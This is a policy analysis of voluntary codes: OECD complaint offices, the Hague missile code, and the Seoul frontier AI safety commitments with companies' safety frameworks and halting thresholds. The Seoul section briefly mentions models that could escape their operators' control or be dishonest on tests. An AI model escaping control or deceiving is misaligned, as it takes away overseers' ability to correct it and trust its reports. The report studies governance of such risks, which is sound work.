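Which argument is right probably depends on what the NCP does when a company refuses to take part. Suppose unions complain about a clothing company's supplier. If the NCP investigates even when the company stays away, refusing gives the company no protection. But if the NCP depends on documents that the company would bring to the talks, attending makes an adverse finding more likely, and the company's lawyers will advise against attending, especially if a court is hearing a related case. An NCP can reduce this problem by not using anything from the mediation in its later examination.

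The OECD's figures do not show whether determinations deter companies from mediation. The share of unsuccessful cases with a determination rose in 2025, while the share in which the company had refused mediation fell, the opposite of what deterrence would predict. However, most of these companies had decided whether to attend long before 2025, so they could not have known how many determinations NCPs would issue that year. The causation can also run the other way, because NCPs often issue a determination in response to a company's refusal to talk. Even the trend is uncertain, since the OECD first put the 2024 share at 22 percent and a year later at 12 percent. Comparing refusal rates at NCPs that issue determinations with rates at those that do not would be more informative, provided that the cases were similar.

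Shein took part in mediation in France but did not reach an agreement. It then received an adverse determination, which it disputed. In the Netherlands, Uber and an international alliance of drivers could not agree on the terms of reference for mediation. The Dutch NCP then found that Uber had failed to follow the Guidelines in three respects.

The best example for supporters of determinations is a British case about Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar as sustainable. In March 2019 three NGOs complained that it had readmitted a Thai sugar company as a member despite alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The British NCP's good offices did not resolve the complaint. In January 2022 the NCP found that Bonsucro had not followed the Guidelines on due diligence or on using its influence over the member, but rejected a complaint about its grievance mechanism. The NCP wrote to the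 parties again in September 2024. They resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and later reported that they had agreed on the underlying issues. The determination may have made Bonsucro more willing to settle, but the talks resumed three years after it, and the NCP's follow-up letter was a more immediate prompt.

Governments can also penalise companies for refusing to take part, without passing judgement on the complaint. In Canada, a company that does not engage with the NCP in good faith can lose the government's trade support abroad. This avoids part of the problem with determinations, because the penalty depends on whether the company takes part, not on what it reveals. It also fits the NCP's role, which, according to *Canada's National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct Annual Report 2025*, includes promoting the Guidelines and helping the parties resolve their concerns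 through dialogue.

But a company can attend every session and still refuse to change anything. The threat of losing government support also matters only to companies that want it, such as a mining company that relies on an embassy for introductions. Canada's NCP received only about 2 percent of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, too few to show whether the policy works. In one recent case, a Canadian mining company operating in Ethiopia held what the NCP called a constructive dialogue with an NGO, without reaching a formal agreement. The threat may have helped persuade the company to take part, but the OECD does not say so in its account of the case.

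Few other governments could carry out such a threat, because the officials who grant support often do not know about the complaints. According to the OECD's report on 2025, 17 percent of NCPs tell these officials when companies are involved in cases. Another OECD analysis puts the share at about a quarter, but it leaves out 15 NCPs that have never received a complaint. The two figures are consistent, since nine offices would be 17 percent of all 52 NCPs and 24 percent of the 37 that have received a complaint. An OECD paper on the business case for working with NCPs nevertheless mentions the possible link to economic incentives, along with the cost of unresolved disputes and the publicity that outcomes receive.

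### Criticism from the complainants' side

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that helps people to use the procedure, has practical and fundamental objections to it. Its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* counted three agreements through NCPs and one outside the process. The OECD's total of seven also includes complaints by trade unions and other individuals. OECD Watch welcomed the determinations and recommendations that some NCPs had made, but complained that good results came from a small minority of offices.

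OECD Watch also objects to the way NCPs mediate. Its *Guiding role of NCP* credits only 2 of 51 NCPs with guiding the parties towards agreements that advance the Guidelines and address past harm, although the OECD's own procedures call for this. Suppose that a plantation owner has taken land from a village and offers in mediation to build a school. The villagers may accept because they expect nothing better. A mediator with the Guidelines in mind would ask what the owner proposes to do about the land, rather than close the case as a success just because the parties agreed.

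Mediators can reasonably reply that if they press for one side's interpretation of the rules, the other side will stop trusting the process and may leave. The villagers may also know better than an official in a distant capital whether they would rather have a school now or an uncertain claim to the land. But they need good information to make that choice, and a company usually has better legal advice than a village. A mediator can explain what the Guidelines recommend and still leave the decision to the parties, which would answer much of the criticism.

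OECD Watch's more fundamental objection is that the Guidelines are voluntary. Its *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedies and better business practices, but argues that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly and calls for binding regulation.

The OECD's response deals mainly with the uneven quality of the offices. The OECD also points out that cases without agreement can still be useful, and all but one of the roughly 23 such cases in 2025 ended with recommendations. It relies on peer reviews too, in which NCPs from other countries visit an office and suggest improvements. In 2025, eight governments reported on 68 recommendations from earlier reviews. By their own account, they had carried out 36 completely, 25 partly and 7 not at all. They had most trouble with recommendations that required more resources or a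 new structure, which is a serious limitation because more than a third of the offices in the network have one full-time post or less.

Legislators have begun to make parts of the Guidelines binding, which better offices would not do. The same happened with the fisheries code. The OECD has identified 21 legislative measures in 11 jurisdictions that deal with due diligence on human rights, labour or the environment, and the European Union's directive on the subject refers to NCPs by name. Some of these laws would presumably exist without the Guidelines, since campaigners had wanted them for years, but the Guidelines gave legislators a ready description of what due diligence involves.

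### Guidance for AI companies and the first complaints

The Guidelines apply to multinational AI developers. In February 2026 the OECD released more specific advice, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, at a summit in India. Like the Guidelines, it is voluntary, and it addresses companies that develop or use AI systems as well as those that supply money, hardware, data or code for AI.

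Under the guidance's six measures, a developer whose chatbot gives medical advice should first make responsible conduct part of its policies and management. It should look for actual and potential harm, for example by testing whether the chatbot recommends dangerous doses, and fix what it finds or withdraw the feature. It should then track whether the fix works and tell the public what it has done. If a patient has suffered harm, the company should provide a remedy or cooperate in one where appropriate. Because the guidance also covers potential harm, someone with a legitimate interest could in principle complain about missing tests before anyone got hurt.

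According to the OECD, a company that properly follows existing frameworks for managing AI risk will already meet many of these expectations. The guidance goes further than those frameworks mainly on consulting affected people and providing remedies. It presents its practical examples as suggestions rather than a checklist. This makes the guidance easy to adapt to different companies, but it also makes it harder for a complainant to prove that a company has departed from it.

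OECD Watch's *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI falls short* criticises the guidance for failing to set out the wide range of harm that AI can do to people and the environment, and for not drawing attention to governments as users of AI, including repressive ones that may misuse it. Even so, OECD Watch advises civil society groups to cite the guidance in complaints. According to the Australian National Contact Point's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the OECD had planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the OECD's.

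No NCP appears to have published the outcome of a complaint about a frontier AI model. Such a complaint could have gone unnoticed. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, for example, describes several cases on its *What We Do* page only as involving a multinational's subsidiary, and gives the name in the attached statement. NCPs received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector in 2025, nearly double the historical average, but this category also includes social media and telecommunications.

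The closest published outcome is the Dutch determination on Uber. Among other things, the NCP examined how Uber blocks drivers from its platform, partly through algorithms. It found that the company's practices did not meet the Guidelines' standards on transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaints procedures, and noted allegations of racial bias. The drivers' alliance complained in April 2021, and the NCP published its findings in May 2025. An office with general expertise in business conduct was thus able to assess an automated system, though slowly. But it was judging how the system affected identifiable workers. Deciding whether a developer has adequately tested a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, for example, would require technical knowledge that an office with two or three staff is unlikely to have.

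Another complaint was against a company that now develops large AI models, though it concerned an older product. According to OECD Watch's *Myanmar* (2021), 16 Rohingya refugees complained to Ireland's NCP in December 2021 about Facebook's conduct in Myanmar in 2017. The case moved to the American NCP in June 2022, where it was still under consideration that September.

Complaints about other American AI companies would probably also go to the American NCP. In 2025 NCPs closed 15 cases in which the problem arose in one country that had accepted the Guidelines and the company had its headquarters in another. The NCP of the headquarters country led 10 of them. The American NCP has two to three full-time posts and received 16 percent of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, more than any other. It has traditionally not issued determinations, so a developer that declined mediation there would have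 little reason to fear a public finding. By the end of an average case, the model would probably be obsolete. A Chinese developer would come under the procedure only through its business in a country that has accepted the Guidelines, as Shein did in France.

The number of complaints may keep growing. NCPs received 120 in 2025, more than twice the previous record, and 71 percent came from individuals. The offices have asked for training in handling complaints written by AI systems. The OECD does not attribute the increase to chatbots, but chatbots make it much easier for someone without a lawyer to draft a long complaint, which an official then has to read.

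## The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles: few capable states and absent rivals

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which 93 states launched in November 2002, is a good case for seeing whether a non-binding code works better when only a few parties matter, because few states have ballistic missiles. The small number of states, and the largest powers' ability to detect launches around the world, make missiles easier to track than multinational companies, which a National Contact Point with two officials cannot all watch. Subscribers promise to show restraint in building missiles, report on their policies every year and give notice before they launch. The code now has 145 subscribers, but most of them have no missiles, and China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, which have missiles, have not subscribed.

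### Why the founders chose a code

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight, then falls towards its target in an arc. The rockets that put satellites into orbit use very similar technology. From 1987 a group of mostly Western governments restricted exports of it through an informal club, the Missile Technology Control Regime. Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, credits the club with helping to end Argentina's missile programme and stall Libya's, though he worked on missile policy at the US State Department for many years and so is not a neutral judge. But export controls did not stop North Korea, which copied Soviet Scud missiles and sold the means of making them to Iran, Pakistan and others. In August 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan.

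The club's members then looked for rules that countries outside it might accept. Canada had reportedly proposed a worldwide treaty against medium-range missiles, but dropped it in 1995 for lack of support. Britain suggested a code without legal force, which took three years to complete. According to Van Diepen, a treaty would have needed verification measures that were hard to negotiate, and it might never have been ratified.

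The Code's drafters wanted a text that states with and without missiles could both accept. A ban would have driven away the states that relied on missiles for their defence, while a right for every state to own them would have encouraged their spread. Under the compromise, states should exercise "maximum possible restraint" and reduce their stocks "where possible". The drafters also played down an early plan to reward countries for giving up missiles, because they feared that a government with a suspect programme might join to get help with it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left such governments with little reason to join beyond access to other states' notices and some political credit. Iran also objects that the negotiations took place outside the United Nations and did not include every interested country.

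### Notices, declarations and the meeting in Vienna

Before testing a long-range missile, a subscriber should enter the launch on a restricted website that Austria runs, where the other subscribers can read about it. Subscribers should also file a yearly declaration about their policies on missiles and space rockets. They may invite foreign visitors to a launch site, as Norway, Japan and France have done. They should not support missile programmes in countries that might be developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in breach of international treaties.

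The code does not define which launches require notice or set a deadline for giving it. It also does not cover armed drones or cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. Austria, the "Immediate Central Contact", circulates information but has no inspectors. If a subscriber tests a missile without notice, the code provides no procedure for establishing a breach and no penalty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) notes that another subscriber can raise its concerns in bilateral talks at the annual meeting in Vienna. This is similar to consultation under the UN competition principles.

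The meeting can also issue a public statement, but only by consensus, so a state facing criticism can block it. In 2022 delegates walked out during an argument over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the session ended early without an agreed text. In 2023 at least one state, believed to be Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair, according to Brockmann's *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*. Subscribers did agree on a press release in May 2026, which expressed deep concern about the spread and use of ballistic missiles in several conflicts, according to Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). The foundation is a French institute that the European Union pays to promote the code.

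### What the public can learn about compliance

*The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a review by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the rates at which subscribers file launch notices and declarations are not public. Subscribers can see who has filed, but the public cannot, so the code loses domestic pressure on states to file, much as FAO's anonymous questionnaire does.

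*The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that about a third of subscribers filed a declaration in 2005 and more than two thirds did so a few years later. The increase came especially from states without missiles, after a simplified form was introduced for countries with nothing to declare.

The overall filing rate is therefore a poor guide to what states with ballistic missiles do. Brockmann and Héau counted at least 27 such states in 2022. At least four were outside the code, which leaves about 23 with missiles and 120 without among the 143 subscribers at the time. Two thirds of 143 is about 95, so the code could have reached that filing rate without a declaration from any state with missiles. Maitre and Meyzonnade say that the rate among states with missiles or space rockets is "perfectly satisfactory", and that notice of long-range tests and space launches has become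 general practice. They give no figures for either claim, and they wrote for the same EU-funded project, but nothing in the public record contradicts them.

### Russia and the United States withhold notices

Russia began sending launch notices through the code in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008. It did not announce this, but foreign officials confirmed it to Arms Control Today, which reported Russia's two reasons in *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. First, other subscribers had rejected its proposal to make notices and declarations more optional. Russia said this change might attract countries outside the code, which then included China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Brazil. Second, Russia complained that some subscribers were not sending notices. It presumably meant the United States, which had filed its yearly declarations but never sent a launch notice through the code.

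The Americans also had a reason, having said on joining in 2002 that they would start when a planned centre for sharing early-warning data with Russia was working. The two governments had first agreed on the centre in 1998 but then argued for years over taxes and liability. By 2007 Russian officials were also refusing to go ahead while the United States planned anti-missile bases in Poland and the Czech Republic. The two countries still warned each other of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement, so mostly other states went without the information.

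The other subscribers did very little in response. Two officials expected France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom to go on sending notices, and worried that the Russian and American example would discourage new members. Canada's disarmament ambassador publicly complained that measures like the code were "regrettably falling into disuse". The obvious retaliation, withholding their own notices from Russia, would have made accidents more likely.

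The dispute ended better than the ambassador feared. In May 2010 American officials reportedly wrote to the code's secretariat and agreed to give notice of most missile and satellite launches, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*. Russia also resumed giving notice at some point. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) describes both countries as fulfilling their obligations under the code. Complaints from other subscribers may have influenced the American decision, but so may the change of president in 2009, and the letter is confidential.

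### More notice, but not fewer missiles

The most dangerous misunderstanding would be one nuclear power mistaking another's test for an attack. Several pairs of rivals have their own agreements to prevent this.

| Agreement | Year | Launches covered | Parties that subscribe to the Hague Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | 1988 | Long-range ballistic missiles | Both |
| India and Pakistan | 2005 | Ballistic missile tests | India, since 2016 |
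| China and Russia | 2009 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Russia |

These countries would probably warn each other even without the Hague Code. In March 2023 Russia said it would stop giving notices under New START, a treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, but would keep giving notice of missile tests under a 1988 agreement, as ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reported. It kept them even though the war in Ukraine had made relations extremely bad. Giving notice protects the state running the test, because others are less likely to mistake the test for an attack and respond.

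The code itself therefore probably affects who receives notices and which launches they cover. A country under the flight path of an American satellite launch would get no notice under the 1988 agreement, because it is not a party and the agreement does not cover space rockets. The 2010 change in American policy is the best evidence that the code matters here, because the change concerned the practice named in the code and the 1988 agreement already met the need to warn Russia.

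The evidence that the code affected the number of missiles is much weaker. The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but Brockmann and Héau say this is partly because many states retired old Soviet-made weapons. The decline had also begun before the code. By Van Diepen's count, some 13 countries had lost or given up their missiles by the late 1990s. Meanwhile, a small group of states with large programmes deployed many more types of missile.

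The number of states with cruise missiles rose from 3 to at least 25 over the same twenty years. Governments more likely bought them because they are useful in war than because of the code. It restricts ballistic missiles so lightly that it can hardly have caused a switch like the one Nestlé made when it advertised toddler milk while keeping to its limits on infant formula. Some subscribers have wanted for years to extend the code to cruise missiles, but have not secured agreement.

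### The effect of rivals outside

In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. Taiwanese sources said it came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had received warnings, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and gave too little detail. On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments, all subscribers to the code, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, says a notice should include the general class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction. China's ambassador called the statement "political" and said China was not bound by the code or by its own earlier voluntary notices.

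The 41 governments wanted more from China than they have promised each other. The Hague Code sets no deadline for giving notice, so China could have subscribed, given the same few hours' notice and claimed to have complied. The lack of a deadline mattered, as well as China's absence from the code.

The case also shows an advantage and a drawback of having few capable states. Dozens of governments learned of a single test and objected to it within weeks. But with so few capable states, each one that stays out leaves a large gap. Suppose ten states make 100 launches a year. Nine subscribe and give notice of every launch, while the tenth makes 40 launches and stays out. Ninety percent of the launching states then follow the code, but notices cover only 60 percent of launches. Recruiting fifty more countries without rockets would not raise that figure. (The number of signatures on an AI safety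 commitment can mislead in the same way when a leading developer has not signed.) By August 2023 all 48 European states had subscribed, but only 3 of the 15 in the Middle East, where several states have missiles. Qatar joined the following year.

Most of the evidence on launch notices suggests that absent rivals do not make the states inside the code behave worse. The United States agreed to send notices in 2010 although China was outside the code, and India subscribed in 2016 although China and Pakistan were both outside. Before Russia suspended its notices in 2008, it did cite the outsiders to argue for looser rules, but the other subscribers refused to loosen them, and Russia's complaint about missing notices concerned states inside the code. Russia may also have been looking for a pretext, as it had suspended its participation in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe only weeks earlier.

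Restraint in building missiles costs a state military strength that a rival may keep. In 1987 Moscow and Washington agreed by treaty to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while other countries remained free to build them. In February 2008 Russia proposed a worldwide ban, which suggests that it disliked being bound when others were not. The 1987 treaty lapsed in 2019. In May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief told the annual meeting of states subscribing to the code that there were no treaty-based limits on the spread, acquisition or use of missiles (Nakamitsu 2026). States plausibly show less restraint, then, when their rivals have not joined an agreement. The code itself is not a good test of this, because "maximum possible restraint" is too vague for anyone to measure how much a subscriber has shown.

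A state outside the code can also supply missiles to a subscriber. Russia began firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine in December 2023, and Brockmann reports signs that it may be cooperating more closely with North Korea on missile and space technology in return. Subscribers promise not to support programmes like North Korea's. Such cooperation would be hard to reconcile with that promise, and even paying for the missiles arguably breaks it. At the 2026 meeting, Japan criticised the arms trade between the two countries, and the European Union condemned Russia's missile strikes. Russia could reply that buying weapons is not supporting a programme, and nobody at the meeting had the authority to decide whether it had broken its promise.

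## The Seoul commitments: AI companies promise safety thresholds

Like ballistic missiles, the most capable AI models come from a small number of producers. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this second promise is far more demanding than the "maximum possible restraint" of the Hague Code, because it could force a company to give up a product it has already paid to build.

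### Eight paragraphs and one deadline

The AGORA database of AI policies includes the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Suppose a developer plans to train a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Under paragraph I, the developer should assess this risk before deploying the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, it should set a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable and explain its choice. For example, it might decide that no model should enable a biology student to do work that now takes an experienced virologist.

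Paragraph III covers the safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold. The developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests and protect its "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Paragraph IV asks the developer to say in advance what it will do if the model reaches the threshold anyway. "In the extreme", if no safeguard brings the risk down, it should not develop or deploy the model at all. The other four paragraphs ask the developer to keep improving its methods, give staff responsibility for them, tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play.

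The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text contains no other deadline.

Each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Its home government may contribute "as appropriate". The company may also withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. The commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company whose models have fallen behind could argue that the commitments no longer cover it.

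The rule on revision matters even more. The companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if the companies publicly explain the changes. Because the halting clause is in paragraph IV, a company can argue that it may drop the clause from its own framework and still honour the commitments, as long as it gives its reasons.

Nobody has the job of monitoring the signatories or hearing complaints about them. The text mentions breaches of a company's thresholds but does not define a breach of the commitments themselves. It does not even provide for the voluntary talks that a government can request under the UN competition principles. In its press release, the UK government nevertheless emphasised the companies' promise not to develop or deploy models with excessive risks.

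There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

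### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had frameworks before the summit. Several others, including Meta and xAI, published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined in the same period, bringing the total to twenty.

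The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise in public. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, is more lenient and counts any published framework for severe risks. Its undated early list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven companies, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories had no published framework, but they explain at most six of the ten failures that the Midas Project found, so it evidently judged at least four published frameworks incomplete. One of these was xAI's, which was still a draft.

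The total was still twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). According to a later copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, have not kept the promise.

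The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers two of the eight companies, Z.ai and Mistral. Neither had a framework by 3 June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence and almost sixteen months after the deadline.

Twelve of the twenty companies complied, a rate of 60 percent. The commitments' effect on publication must be smaller, since three of the twelve already had a framework. The rush before the deadline is good evidence that the commitments affected some of the other nine, at least in when they published. Companies that had independently reached the same view of the risks would have been unlikely to finish their documents in the same fortnight. The long standstill afterwards suggests that the deadline and the publicity around the summit had more influence than the promise itself, which still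 applied to the remaining eight. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large frontier AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, so any new American framework is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's count could include a company whose document leaves out most of what the Seoul text asks for. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployed models and arrangements for changing the framework. But METR finds capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies have both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm. Cohere, a Canadian company, has neither.

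Even these figures are generous. METR credits the chipmaker NVIDIA with a condition for halting development because of a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The sentence doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary or who would decide.

A precise threshold can still be undemanding. Under xAI's framework, a model is acceptable for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Meta's highest threshold has a different weakness. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a rival's model could already enable the same attack, the threshold would arguably not apply to Meta's model.

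Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The grading is strict, and the team acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But companies could do much better by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best provision from each would score 54 percent, three times the median.

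The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, which includes audits and rules on who makes the final decision. Banks and airlines have used such arrangements for decades, so immature science is unlikely to explain the gap. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies and averaged their marks. Its grades for safety frameworks put the leading American developers in roughly the order one would expect from METR's comparison.

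| Company | Condition for halting deployment (METR) | Condition for halting development (METR) | Governance score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 35% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 12% | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 15% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 38% | Not graded |
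| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 21% | Not graded |

The columns are not strictly comparable. METR's entries date from December 2025, and several companies had revised their frameworks by the time the Future of Life Institute's panel graded them. The panel also considered more than governance, which may be why it graded Google DeepMind fairly well even though the company has the lowest governance score in the table.

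All three assessments mainly cover what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. They also suggest that companies with less capable models can write ambitious documents more easily, because they are less likely to have to act on them. That could explain why G42 scores higher on governance than OpenAI.

### From paper to practice

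Soon after the summit, a forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, praised the promise but complained that hardly anyone checked whether companies followed their existing policies. Checking is still difficult. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had carried out most of their frameworks, but the institute cannot verify these claims, which are self-reports much like governments' answers to the FAO.

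In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of its thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, it responded by tightening the security of the model's weights and making the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. This is fairly direct evidence that a framework can change what a company does, because Anthropic had linked those safeguards to that threshold. But Anthropic had adopted its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments can't explain much of the response.

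The best-known accusation of a breach concerned Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Twenty-two days later it published a short "model card", a summary of the model's abilities and test results. A fuller report came only at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

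Google denied this. According to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), the company said it was fulfilling its commitments and had put the model through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. It named Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) but acknowledged sharing the model with the institute only after release. In April a Google manager had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would come with the full launch. But the model was already available to users of Google's free chatbot.

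The parliamentarians' case was stronger on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. Signatories promise to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text in AGORA sets no deadline. They also promise to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google could therefore publish its results weeks after release and still claim to have complied. But a safety report is much less useful once the public is using the model, because outsiders can no longer object before the release and the company has a strong reason not to withdraw a popular product.

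No institution existed to settle the question, so the dispute ended with an accusation and a denial, and the meaning of "public transparency" is no clearer than before.

Other practices fall short of what a reader of the Seoul text might expect. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". But a model that can escape its operators' control or help an employee steal secrets is dangerous as soon as staff start using it. OpenAI also said it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any external body. Neither practice clearly breaks the commitments, which leave the timing of outside tests and the sharing of confidential information to the company's judgement.

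### Permission to follow the rivals

Some frameworks have also become weaker since publication. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it might give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but later said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind also weakened some of its commitments. Neither company clearly justified the changes, although the Seoul text asks signatories to explain such revisions. This failure is easier to establish than most because anyone can compare the versions and look for a justification.

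Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its standards if its competitors do. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

Suppose three developers protect their models against skilled criminals, and each has a clause of this kind. One of them cuts its security budget. The second cites that cut to justify its own, and the third then cites both. The second and third have followed their frameworks exactly, but the frameworks no longer hold security above the level of the least careful company.

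There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous capability a few months later from a company with worse safeguards. The careful developer will also have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. A company that expects to abandon a promise in that situation is more honest if it says so in advance.

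Anthropic adopted this argument in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training comparable models if a model needed stronger security than it could provide, and would not resume until it could provide that security. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge to pause unilaterally, and Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

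The revised policy has other checks. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals plays a major part. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. Anthropic therefore seems to have followed the Seoul rule on revision while giving up much of what the halting clause was for.

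METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, called the change further evidence that society is not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried about a "frog-boiling effect". A fixed threshold lets everyone see when a company must stop. Without one, the company may accept slightly more risk with each new model and never reach a point at which stopping seems necessary. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause.

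Anthropic's argument explains its current incentives better than it explains why the company made the original pledge. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is only valuable if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. But Anthropic may have hoped at the time that governments would soon require every developer to do the same. If so, the revision shows how much the voluntary promise depended on the expectation of law.

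Frequent revisions also make outside judgement difficult. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight new versions of Anthropic's policy since the Seoul summit. The average National Contact Point case takes about as long to conclude as the time that has passed since the summit. An office that judged Anthropic's conduct at that pace would have to keep checking which version of the policy applied.

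By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for some form of pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. They are closer to an invitation to negotiate a treaty than to the 2024 Seoul commitments, which a company could keep on its own.

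### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese commitments

Clauses that depend on what competitors do give companies that did not sign the commitments some influence over those that did. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed at Seoul, and neither did Baidu or ByteDance.

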